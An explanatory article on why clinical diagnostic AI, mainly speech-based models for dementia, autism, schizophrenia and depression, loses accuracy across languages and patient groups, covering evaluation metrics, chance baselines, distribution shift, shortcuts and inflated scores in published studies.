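# Unequal accuracy of clinical AI across languages and patient groups

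## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to be less accurate for one group?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that uses measurements from a person, such as a voice recording, a scan or blood test results, to estimate how likely they are to have a particular disease. Pérez-Toro, Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia*, trained one on English speakers describing a picture, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the version that combined speech timing with word choice scored 0.88 on new English speakers but 0.65 on Spanish speakers in Chile.

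Lower accuracy for one group could mean that the model misses more sick people, gives more healthy people a false alarm, or produces scores that don't separate sick people from healthy ones at all. Each problem would need a different remedy, and a single accuracy figure is often not enough to distinguish them.

### From a recording to a score

Training starts with people whose diagnosis is already known. Software turns each person's recording into a list of numbers, which researchers call features: the average length of a pause, say, or the share of words that are nouns. The training procedure then searches for a formula f that turns the features x into a prediction close to the true diagnosis y, with 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe the standard recipe. A loss function L measures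 how far each prediction lies from the truth, for instance by the squared difference, and the procedure picks the formula with the smallest average loss over the n people in the training data:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

That sum includes only training participants. The method works if future patients come from the same population, but it may not work for anyone else.

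A flexible formula can overfit, meaning it fits the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new people, even from the same population. Researchers therefore test it on people left out of the training. Pérez-Toro and colleagues trained on 80% of their English speakers and tested on the remaining 20%.

The test data should come from people who don't appear anywhere in the training data, even in other recordings. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained speech models to detect depression, varying only whether the training data included other clips of the test speakers. The test clips and the number of training clips stayed the same. One model classified 97.65% of the test clips correctly with the overlap and 58.74% without it. With the overlap, the model's internal representation also identified which of the 38 test speakers was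 talking 91% of the time, so the model could probably classify clips by matching voices to labels. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) found a smaller drop in voice data on Parkinson's disease, from 0.892 to 0.780 on the 0.5-to-1 scale, though their two set-ups also differed in a few other ways.

Overlap between the people in the training and test data also distorts comparisons between languages. A within-language test is meant to use new people who speak the language of the training data. A between-language test uses speakers of a language absent from the disease training data, without adjusting the model. Because these speakers were not in the training data, overlap can inflate only the within-language score, making the gap between the two scores look bigger than it is.

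### From a score to a decision

A clinic needs a threshold to act on a model's score. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, with more extensive surgery for every woman at or above it. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a woman with cancer needs. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range at 5% to 40%, which shows how much the choice depends on judgements about harms.

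In a test on 894 women, the 10% threshold gave these counts:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or higher) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Cleared (below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |
| Total | 434 | 460 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 296 of 460, or 64%. People with benign tumours count as healthy. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 36%.

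Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, so its precision was 72%. A woman with a positive result would want this figure, since she does not yet know whether she has cancer.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, here 710 of 894, or 79%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. Here it is 828/1012, or 0.82. The formula leaves out true negatives, so swapping the labels can change the score, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If the benign tumours are counted as the positives, the same 894 decisions give 0.76. F1 remains common, although Van Calster and colleagues tested 32 measures against two basic requirements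 and found that it was the only one to fail both.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. For ADNEX it is 0.91. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold and the model would miss every cancer.

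A language group could easily have a milder problem, in which the model scores all its members too low but might still rank them correctly relative to one another. A new threshold would then correct much of the error, which it can't do when the AUC is 0.5, because the model is ranking patients no better than chance.

A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the disease occurs. Among people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the disease. ADNEX underestimated risk in this test, where there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A model that overestimates risk in one group and underestimates it in another can look well calibrated overall, so Van Calster and colleagues suggest drawing separate calibration plots for subgroups.

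### What guessing would score

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a useless model would score. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derives the expected scores of a model that flags a share θ of people at random. Its expected sensitivity and false positive rate are both θ. Its expected precision is π, the share of sick people in the sample, regardless of θ. Its expected F1 is 2πθ / (π + θ).

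For a sample in which half the people are sick, that gives:

| Measure | Coin toss | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.5 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Lipton and colleagues proved that a model with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging every patient. In a sample where half the patients are ill, flagging everyone gives an F1 of about 0.67, so a model that scores 0.6 does worse than that. In a well-known set of heart-disease records from Cleveland, where 139 of 303 patients are ill, flagging everyone gives 0.629. Two of the five standard algorithms that van de Bijl and colleagues tried on these records scored below the flag-everyone baseline on their test split.

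A low F1 is just as ambiguous. In a group of 100 sick and 100 healthy people, a model that flags ten people, all of them sick, has an F1 of 0.18. A model that flags 20 people at random, ten of them sick, has an F1 of 0.17. Despite the similar scores, the first model may only need a lower threshold, while the second model's flags are unrelated to the disease. The table of counts (the confusion matrix) shows the difference.

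Accuracy can mislead when a sample is unbalanced. If one person in 100 is ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses the person who is ill. In the depression dataset of Yeh and colleagues, 133 of 189 participants were not depressed, so calling everyone healthy would be 70% accurate. If the test speakers had a similar mix, the 58.74% accuracy was lower than calling everyone healthy would have achieved.

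Calibration has no chance level. A model that assigns every person the average risk of the sample is perfectly calibrated, even though its AUC is 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

Because test sets are small, a model with no skill can score above or below an AUC of 0.5 by chance. The Chilean sample had 47 patients and 47 healthy controls (participants without the disease). In a sample of that size, such a model would have an AUC between about 0.38 and 0.62 19 times out of 20. An AUC of 0.65 is just outside that range, so it is weak evidence of some skill.

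### How an average hides a group

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 people. The model is right for 90% of the 900 who speak the majority language and for 55% of the other 100. That makes 810 + 55 = 865 correct decisions, an overall accuracy of 86.5%, and someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem. The smaller a group is, the less its errors affect the overall figure. Even if the model did no better than a coin toss for the 100, overall accuracy would fall only to 86%.

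Reporting accuracy separately for each group helps, but it can still hide whether the errors fall on sick or healthy people. For example, a model might be tested on two groups, each with 50 sick and 50 healthy people. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity 70% in group A, and sensitivity is 70% and specificity 90% in group B, accuracy is 80% in both. Yet the model misses five sick people in group A and 15 in group B. Fairness criteria such as equalised odds, which requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups, are based on such error counts.

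### Three ways the data can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Fields use different names for the types of shift, but three types cover most shifts between patient groups.

A model can become less accurate when the mix of patients changes, even if the relationship between their measurements and their risk does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. The same measurements still imply the same risk, but the measurements that are now common were rare in the training data. Flexible models tend to perform better in this situation than simple ones, whose formula may fit only the range where most of the training data lay.

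In prevalence shift, the frequency of disease changes, but sick people and healthy people each look the same as before. Research samples are often designed so that half the people are sick, a proportion rarely found in clinics. If ADNEX kept its sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 10% of tumours were malignant, its precision would fall from 72% to 23% and its accuracy from 79% to 67%. Two groups can therefore differ in accuracy only because one contains more sick people.

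Bayes' rule can correct predicted risks for a difference in disease frequency between the training sample and the population. If half the training sample was sick, a prediction of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. In a population where 10% have the disease, multiplying those odds by 1/9 gives a risk of about 31%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that such corrections assume nothing else has shifted. AUC compares sick people with healthy people and does not depend on how many there are of each, so disease frequency alone cannot explain a fall from 0.88 to 0.65.

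Finally, the relation between input and disease can change, so that the same measurements imply a different risk. Doctors used to define sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by signs of inflammation. They later redefined it by signs of organ failure, so a patient with unchanged test results could gain or lose the diagnosis. Butler and colleagues also imagine two hospitals whose monitors give different readings for the same patient. Someone would have to calibrate the monitors against each other. Giving more weight to training patients who resemble those at the new hospital would not help, because the same reading means something different there.

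Butler and colleagues write that mixed shifts are more common than pure ones in healthcare. A change of language is likely to be mixed too. The new speakers may differ in age, the clinic may see more advanced disease, and a pause length that is ordinary in one language may be unusual in the other.

### Confounders and shortcuts

A confounder is something that varies along with the disease or the group, so its effect can be mistaken for theirs. If the Spanish-speaking patients in a study were ten years older than the English-speaking ones, a drop in accuracy might come from age rather than language. Pérez-Toro and colleagues chose participants so that the groups were similar in age, sex and years of education, which makes those three explanations less likely but doesn't rule out others.

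Confounders matter for explaining a gap, but for prediction alone they can be useful information. Age, for example, helps to predict many diseases. Dockès and colleagues removed the influence of age from the features in UK Biobank, a large British health study, before predicting who smoked. Predictions got worse in every configuration they tested.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. Many machine-learning papers also call this a confounder, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends distinguishing the two terms. Its examples include pneumonia models that relied on markers of which hospital an image came from. Training rewards only a small average loss, so a model will tend to rely on the hospital marker if it is easier to learn than the signs of pneumonia.

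Testing a model on held-out people from the same dataset does not expose a shortcut. Suppose that 90% of patients, but only 10% of healthy controls, were recorded in a room with a humming ventilator. A model that detects only the hum would reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on new people from that study. In a second country, where everyone was recorded in the same quiet room, its performance would fall to chance. If people there also spoke another language, the result would look just like a failure to generalize across languages.

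## How did voice models for autism, schizophrenia and depression do in a new language?

Autistic people often speak with unusual pitch, rhythm or pauses, and published models that use these differences have classified between 57% and 96% of voice samples correctly. In *Vocal markers of autism*, Rybner and colleagues (2022) rebuilt one of these models and tested it on new children, a new speaking task and a new language. It did better than chance on new children but failed completely in the new language. Later studies of schizophrenia and depression found similar drops in accuracy, although most can't separate the effect of language from other differences between the recordings.

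### Autism in Danish and English

Rybner and colleagues found 23 studies in a literature search and copied the method of one that had reported 88% accuracy. They chose a fairly simple method because complex ones overfit more easily. It summarises 87 standard acoustic features, such as pitch and loudness, over each whole recording. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, then uses these summaries to separate autistic from neurotypical (non-autistic) children.

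The Danish recordings came from 24 autistic and 27 neurotypical children, who retold stories and described short videos. The US English recordings came from 50 autistic and 31 neurotypical children, who only retold stories. All of them were boys with verbal and cognitive skills in the typical range. The researchers first removed background noise, which an earlier autism model had relied on.

One model was trained on the Danish stories, one on the Danish videos and one on the US stories. Each consisted of five support vector machines that voted on every recording.

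| Test | Number of tests | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New children, same study and task | 3 | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Same children, different task | 2 | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| New language, same kind of task | 2 | 0.40 and 0.45 |

A coin toss would score about 0.5 here, so the models did slightly worse than guessing in the new language. In some cases they missed every autistic child. (An F1 score for autism alone would then be 0, so the published scores probably average over the two groups.)

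The American boys were somewhat older than the Danish boys and more varied in age, which could have caused the failure. Rybner and colleagues repeated the test with only age-matched children, and the models still did not transfer. That makes age an unlikely explanation, but the two sets of recordings also came from different studies, which used different equipment and stories.

The spread from 0.59 to 0.89 on new children is also worrying, because the same training procedure produced all three scores. Some of the spread may be luck, since one of the test sets had only 18 children. Training on half of the participants seemed to give worse results, but going from two thirds to four fifths brought no reliable improvement. A much larger dataset might still help, since the study had only 132 children in total.

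### Which cues do languages share?

Northwestern University's *AI detects autism speech patterns across different languages* describes a more encouraging result that Joseph Lau, Molly Losh and colleagues published the same year. They recorded English and Cantonese speakers, with and without autism, telling the story of a wordless picture book. Their algorithm found some features that predicted autism in both languages and others that predicted it in only one. Rhythm was the most prominent predictor.

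The two results are compatible. Lau and colleagues trained their algorithm on recordings in both languages, so they learned which cues the languages share, but not how well a model trained only on English would do on Cantonese speakers. Rybner and colleagues summarised each feature over a whole recording, which discards much of its rhythm, and they acknowledged that this probably left out relevant information. A model built on rhythm might have transferred better from Danish to English, but neither study tested that.

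In *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026) trained models on two languages and tested them on a third, using recordings of 12 Finnish, nine French and 66 Slovak children. They describe the transfer to Finnish and Slovak as moderately successful and the transfer to French as poor.

The models' F1 scores look less impressive next to the score a model would get by flagging everyone. The published figures seem to be based on counts of short speech clips rather than children, and 84% of the Finnish clips came from autistic boys. The last column below is calculated from the number of clips in each group.

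| Test language | Trained on the same language: accuracy, F1 | Trained on the other two: accuracy, F1 | Flag every clip: accuracy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 84%, 0.89 | 68%, 0.79 | 84%, 0.91 |
| Slovak | 63%, 0.68 | 56%, 0.70 | 56%, 0.72 |
| French | 68%, 0.56 | 28%, 0.42 | 57%, 0.73 |

No model in the table has a higher F1 than you would get by flagging every clip. The Slovak results are the most informative because they cover by far the most children. In Slovak, the within-language model was right somewhat more often than a model that flags everyone, but the between-language model was not.

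The French accuracy of 28% is far below a coin toss. Together with the F1 of 0.42, it implies that the model correctly classified only about 5% of the clips from non-autistic children and a bit less than half of those from autistic children. Some cue must have pointed the wrong way, and with just three non-autistic French children in the study, it could be a quirk of one or two voices.

The models also relied on partly different cues in each language. Pitch mattered in all three, but the other important features were mainly voice quality in Finnish, the overall shape of the sound spectrum in Slovak, and loudness and vowel resonances in French. Myllylä and Kakouros (2026), in *Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech*, directly compared the acoustics of autistic and non-autistic speech. Across a corpus of the three languages, autistic speakers had a lower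 typical pitch and a clearer, less breathy voice. The Slovak speakers showed the difference in pitch but not the one in voice quality. A model that learned from Finnish children to treat a clear voice as a sign of autism could therefore misclassify Slovak children.

### Schizophrenia in four languages

Parola, Rybner and colleagues (2023), in *Vocal markers of schizophrenia*, ran a similar test with more people and more languages. They used over 4,000 recordings of 231 patients and 238 matched controls, who spoke Danish, German, Mandarin or Japanese. Their models had an F1 of 0.70 to 0.80 on new speakers of the training language, but performed close to chance on speakers of a different language.

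Parola and colleagues also tried two ways of combining languages. First, they trained a single model on several languages at once. They also tried a mixture of experts, in which each language has its own model and the final prediction is a weighted sum of theirs, so a new speaker could in principle benefit from whichever model suits their voice best. Both methods reached an F1 of 0.55 to 0.60, which the researchers considered far too low for clinical use. In a sample this evenly split, flagging everyone as a patient would give an F1 of about 0.66.

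Parola and colleagues illustrate the failure with a model trained on Danish and tested on German, a closely related language. Rybner and colleagues also failed to transfer a model between two Germanic languages. Training a model on a language from the same family evidently does not guarantee that it will work in the new one.

### Depression: retraining or transfer?

Many two-language studies of depression never test a model on a language missing from its training data. In *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a method developed on Italian speech to a dataset of 52 Mandarin speakers and reached an F1 of up to 0.90. They call this strong cross-linguistic generalizability. However, they appear to have trained the model afresh on Mandarin speakers. If so, the result shows that the method works in both languages, but it is little evidence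 of whether a model trained on Italian would work on Mandarin.

In *Speech and Text Foundation Models for Depression Detection* (2025), Gómez-Zaragozá, Marín-Morales and colleagues compared models on an English and a Spanish dataset. Their speech models had an F1 of about 0.60 on both, while their text models had 0.70 on the English one and 0.45 on the Spanish one. In *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression* (2025), Le, Nakamura and colleagues looked for acoustic features that behave consistently in 123 Vietnamese and 128 Japanese speakers. Like Lau's work on autism, this approach can identify promising cues, but it needs data from both languages from the start.

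Where such data exist, training on both languages may help. *M3L* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on speech and transcripts from English and Chinese participants. Its best F1 on the Chinese test data was 0.87, compared with 0.83 after training on Chinese alone, and further training on Chinese raised it to 0.91. These scores are much higher than those of Parola's multi-language models, but the studies covered different diseases, and the *M3L* model used transcripts as well as sound and already had data from Chinese patients to train on.

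### Depression models in an unseen language

Tao and colleagues summarise earlier between-language tests, which gave mixed results. In one study, which predicted the severity of depression across German, Hungarian and Italian, the typical error was between 8.3 and 9.8 points in most between-language tests, but only 5.1 points when training on German and Hungarian and testing on Italian. In another study, a model trained on English was right for only 48.7% of Mandarin samples. Tao and colleagues suggest that models do worse between tonal languages such as Mandarin, in which pitch distinguishes words, and non-tonal languages. But models for autism and schizophrenia have also failed between Danish, German and English, which are all non-tonal.

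Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, trained models on English interviews and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, five of them depressed. They used WavLM, a large speech model pre-trained on 94,000 hours of English speech, to turn each three-second clip into a list of numbers, then trained several small classifiers on those numbers. For most of the classifiers, a speaker counted as depressed if the classifier flagged at least half of their clips.

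The two simplest classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, classified all ten Mandarin speakers as healthy, so their sensitivity was 0 and their specificity was 1. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small. A model that detects half of all depressed speakers would still miss five in a row about 3% of the time. It is also unclear whether the models ranked the speakers badly or just scored all of them too low, in which case a lower threshold might have improved accuracy.

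A neural network had the highest F1 in this test, 0.71. It flagged all five depressed speakers as depressed, but also four of the five healthy ones. Pattanayak and colleagues rightly dismiss it as useless, although someone who saw only the F1 scores would have picked it as the best model.

Even classifiers trained on Mandarin did poorly on the same ten speakers, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.59 when they used the smaller version of WavLM. The AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.70 when the researchers used all 52 Mandarin speakers, testing on each in turn and training on others, so the Mandarin recordings seem to contain some information about depression. Adding Mandarin speakers to the English training data also helped, and several classifiers then found three or four of the five depressed speakers in the small test set.

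A larger version of WavLM improved the results in English but made them worse in Mandarin. Pattanayak and colleagues think the larger model may have specialised more in the sounds of English, though they did not test this. If they are right, choosing the model with the best English score could give worse results for speakers of other languages.

In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained models on English speakers from the general population. They tested the models on 44 more English speakers and on 50 Swiss German speakers with multiple sclerosis, a disease that can itself affect speech. Their best model's sensitivity and specificity averaged 74%, and they concluded that it generalises moderately well.

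The published figures, however, suggest that the model failed to detect depression in the German speakers. The 74% comes from the two test groups combined, which included 13 depressed English speakers and four depressed German speakers. The model identified all 13 when tested on the English speakers alone, and its sensitivity on the combined group was 76%, or 13 of 17. If the same trained model produced both results, as the description of the experiment implies, it missed all four depressed German speakers. Four people are too few to estimate the model's sensitivity in German, but these results provide no evidence that it works in that language.

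### When the starting score is too high

A model's accuracy can seem to fall sharply on a new dataset because its original score was inflated. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, showed how this can happen even if no speaker appears in both the training and the test data. They combined five datasets (one English, one Italian and three Mandarin) with 590 speakers in total. Their models had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.73 when the training and test data both included speakers from all five datasets. When they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the average AUC fell to between 0.43 and 0.48.

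The share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% in one Mandarin dataset to 52% in the Italian one. A model can exploit this difference by identifying a recording's dataset and giving everyone in the Italian one a high depression score. Polak and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the dataset with at least 97.5% accuracy.

A small example shows how much this could help. Suppose dataset A has 50 depressed and 50 healthy people, and dataset B has 10 depressed and 90 healthy people. A model ignores every sign of depression and gives everyone in A the same high score and everyone in B the same low score. There are 60 × 140 = 8,400 ways to pair a depressed person with a healthy one:

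- In 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs, the depressed person is from A and the healthy one from B, so the ranking is right.
- In 10 × 50 = 500 pairs, it is the other way round, so the ranking is wrong.
- In the other 3,400 pairs, both people are from the same dataset and have the same score. Ties count as half.

The AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74, although it would be 0.5 within each dataset. Disease frequency does not affect the AUC within one dataset, but here it differs between datasets, so knowing which dataset a recording came from helps predict whether the speaker has the disease.

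For the five real datasets, the same calculation gives 0.697. That does not prove that the models used the clue, so Polak and colleagues removed it by dropping participants until about 19% of the speakers in every dataset were depressed. For one set of features, the gap between the combined test and the left-out test shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Dropping a similar number of people without evening out the shares left the gap at 0.209. Much of the apparent fall therefore seems to come from a combined score that was too high.

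Training and testing a model on some of the same speakers can also inflate its within-language score. When Pattanayak and colleagues deliberately allowed this overlap, their F1 within Mandarin rose from 0.63 to 0.86. They found the same flaw in the public code of an earlier study of English and Mandarin, which had reported an F1 near 0.95 within Mandarin.

### When the language stays the same

Rybner and colleagues' test with a different task is the clearest evidence that language is not the only problem. The same Danish boys retold stories and described videos, on the same day and under the same recording conditions. The model had trained on many of their voices, which should have made the test easier. Yet the F1 scores were only 0.60 and 0.66, generally lower than on the original task. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to that task.

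Depression models can also lose accuracy when applied to another dataset in the same language. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, rebuilt a model that detects depression from transcripts of Chinese interviews. It had an F1 of about 0.95 on new people from its own dataset, but performed much worse when they applied it without adjustment to other datasets, mainly two that were also in Chinese. The model used only text, so changes in microphones or room noise could have affected it only through transcript errors. The datasets differed in their interview questions and in how they defined depression.

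*Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* describes a US study that trained a model on pregnant participants and applied it to recordings from general psychiatric groups. Whether the model worked on these groups depended on which screening questionnaire the researchers used to define depression.

Most tests of autism, schizophrenia and depression voice models across languages changed several of these things at once. Rybner and colleagues kept the type of task the same when they moved from Danish to English, but they had no second Danish study to compare with. If a Danish model also scored 0.40 on Danish children recorded by another team, there would be little reason to attribute its failure in the United States to the change in language.

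## How well do speech tests for dementia and Parkinson's disease carry over to another language?

Dementia research has an advantage over the voice studies of autism and depression because researchers in several countries ask people to describe the same drawing, the Cookie Theft picture, which shows a mother and two children in a kitchen. This makes a difference in the task less likely to be mistaken for a difference in language. When Pérez-Toro and colleagues used the picture to test models trained on English with Chilean Spanish speakers, measures of pauses and word length kept most of their accuracy, but measures of word choice did not. The result depended on the algorithm, though, and another study found that measures of words carried over better than measures of sound. Models for Parkinson's disease also tend to lose accuracy in a new language, even when people only repeat syllables.

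### The same picture in English and Spanish

The 117 English speakers came from the Pitt corpus, a collection of American recordings that much dementia research relies on. There were 94 Spanish speakers.

Pérez-Toro and colleagues measured two kinds of features. Timing features include the length of pauses, the share of the recording that is speech, and the time a speaker takes over each word. Word-choice features include the share of words that are nouns or verbs, how specific the words are ("bulldog" is more specific than "animal"), and how far the meaning jumps from one word to the next. The researchers trained one model on each kind and a third on both. These were the AUCs:

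| Features | New English speakers | Chilean Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Word choice | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The combined model looks best in English, but the English test group had only about 23 people, and differences this large would be common even if the three models were equally good (the p-values range from 0.52 to 0.96). In Spanish, the timing model did significantly better than the word-choice model (p = 0.015) and the combined model (p = 0.005). Adding word choice to timing seems to have made predictions worse in Spanish, perhaps because the combined model relied on vocabulary cues that only work in English.

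### How firm is the advantage of timing?

The Spanish speakers were meant to be an independent test group, but their results influenced the choice of model. The researchers tried 24 settings of their algorithm and, for each kind of feature, reported the setting with the best AUC across the English and Spanish tests. This tends to make the published scores higher than the models would get on new people.

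By a rough calculation, if 24 models had no predictive ability and their scores were independent, the best of them would have an expected AUC of about 0.62 on 94 people. The real settings resemble one another, which reduces this effect of chance, but the researchers also tried different subsets of words, which increases it. The effect is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.75, but it could explain much of the 0.64 for word choice.

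The best timing model in the English test used measurements from all words and from stop words (common words such as "the"), while the best one in the Spanish test used only those from stop words. Because the models differed, the small drop from 0.79 to 0.75 doesn't show how much accuracy a single, fixed model would lose.

A more serious problem is that the ranking reversed when the researchers repeated the Spanish test with a support vector machine. Word choice had an AUC of 0.603, while timing reached at most 0.458. A model with no skill would often produce either figure in a sample of this size, so they don't show that word choice transfers better. But if long pauses were a simple and strong sign of dementia in both languages, the support vector machine should have been able to use them too. Either the tree-based model found a pattern that the support vector machine missed, or its AUC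 of 0.75 was partly luck.

The study also tested transfer only from English to Spanish. The Chilean patients were less impaired on average, scoring 22.1 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of cognition, compared with 20.0 for the English-speaking patients. Milder cases could be harder to detect in any language.

### Predicting how impaired a patient is

Pérez-Toro and colleagues also used the features to predict each patient's MMSE score. These were the correlations between predicted and actual scores:

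| Features | English-speaking patients | Spanish-speaking patients |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Word choice | 0.27 | −0.31 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The negative correlation means the Spanish speakers with better predicted scores tended to have worse actual ones. Timing features again look like the only ones that transfer. The researchers cite a similar result from the ADReSS-M challenge, in which an English-trained model that used silences predicted the scores of Greek speakers.

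A correlation only shows that a model ranks patients roughly correctly. The predicted scores were inaccurate. In Spanish, the timing model's typical error (root-mean-squared error) was 6.2 points. Guessing the English patients' average of 20 for every Chilean patient would have given a typical error of about 4.4 points.

The evidence for the correlations is also weaker than the published p-values suggest. The p-values for timing are given as below 0.001 in both languages, but a correlation of 0.39 among 47 patients has a p-value of about 0.007, and one of 0.43 among 12 patients has a p-value of about 0.16. Twelve is a fifth of the English-speaking patients, and the other two English p-values are consistent with a group of that size.

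### Earlier tests in English, German and Spanish

Two years earlier, Pérez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's across Three Languages Using Speech and Language Features*, had tested every direction between three languages. They used recordings of 186 English, 205 German and 57 Colombian Spanish speakers. Their measure was the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing. The table gives the best result for each pair of languages:

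| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Spanish | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 65% | 57% |
| Spanish | 67% | 78% | 59% |
| German | 64% | 70% | 70% |

All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of features and published the best. Even so, most between-language results are well below the within-language ones. An older study of English and German that the researchers cite found a larger drop. Its models scored 86% within German and 77% within English, but only slightly above chance when trained on one language and tested on the other.

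The German-trained model did as well on Spanish speakers as on German ones, while the Spanish-trained model fell from 78% on Spanish speakers to 59% on German ones. This difference may have little to do with the languages. The German speakers described a different picture, and many of those counted as patients had only mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia. No model did better than 70% on the German speakers.

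The features used by the best models fit the later finding about timing. In all three languages, the best within-language model used words or grammar as well as sound. Five of the six best between-language models used sound alone, and all five included pause lengths or speech rhythm. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because the two studies shared several researchers and both took their English recordings from the Pitt corpus.

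### When words carry over better than sound

Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection*, found the opposite pattern. They trained models on two or three of four languages (English, Chinese, Spanish and Greek) and tested them on languages left out of training. Standard models that used only sound were right for 60% to 66% of the test samples, compared with 65% to 72% for those that used only transcripts.

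The two findings may not conflict, because "words" meant different things in the two studies. Pérez-Toro and colleagues counted nouns and measured how specific each word was. Girish and colleagues used large text models pre-trained on many languages, which tend to represent a word and its translation with similar numbers. Such models could pick up what people talk about even when the grammar differs.

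The tasks also differed, as the English speakers described a picture while the Spanish speakers read a set text aloud. People pause differently when they read, so an acoustic model could fail on the Spanish recordings even if language made no difference. Transcripts from a reading task are also an odd test of word choice, since everyone is supposed to say the same words. Patients' transcripts can differ from those of controls only through misreadings, omissions and transcription errors.

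When the training data included all four languages, the same kinds of sound models classified 86% to 96% of samples correctly. Those scores may have been inflated, which would explain some of the drop to 60–66%. Patients made up 27% of the Spanish samples and 66% of the Greek ones, so recognising the dataset would have helped a model guess the diagnosis, as it did in the depression data of Polak and colleagues. Girish and colleagues describe balancing the classes, which may have removed some of this advantage.

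### What does 82% across four languages mean?

Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech*, report an F1 score of 82% across English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, which they describe as strong cross-linguistic generalization. However, the training data for that experiment included all four languages, so the score does not show how well the model works in a language it was not trained on. The model also classifies transcripts rather than sound.

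They ran four such tests, each time training on three languages and testing on the fourth. The last column below gives the F1 a model would get by flagging everyone as a patient, calculated from the published numbers of patients and controls.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on the other three | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 76% | 72% |
| Arabic | 82% | 71% | 72% |
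| Hindi | 82% | 61% | 77% |
| Chinese | no model | 96% | 100% |

If these are F1 scores for detecting patients, as the term usually implies, only the English result beats flagging everyone.

The Chinese score is the highest, but it is almost useless as a measure of accuracy. The researchers report that their Chinese dataset has no speakers without dementia, so the model could not raise a false alarm. An F1 of 96% then means that it flagged about 92% of the patients, and it might have flagged the same share of healthy Chinese speakers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslinguistic Acoustic Feature-based Dementia Classification using Advanced Learning Architectures*, counted 15 healthy speakers in what appears to be the same collection, so a small test for false alarms may have been possible.

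The Arabic and Hindi data are translations of English transcripts from the Pitt corpus, so the patients were Americans who spoke English. Three Hindi speakers translated the transcripts by hand, while human annotators corrected a GPT-4 translation for the Arabic version. Testing on these translations can show whether a model handles Arabic or Hindi text, but not whether it would detect dementia in someone who speaks Arabic, because a translation won't contain mistakes that only an Arabic speaker would make.

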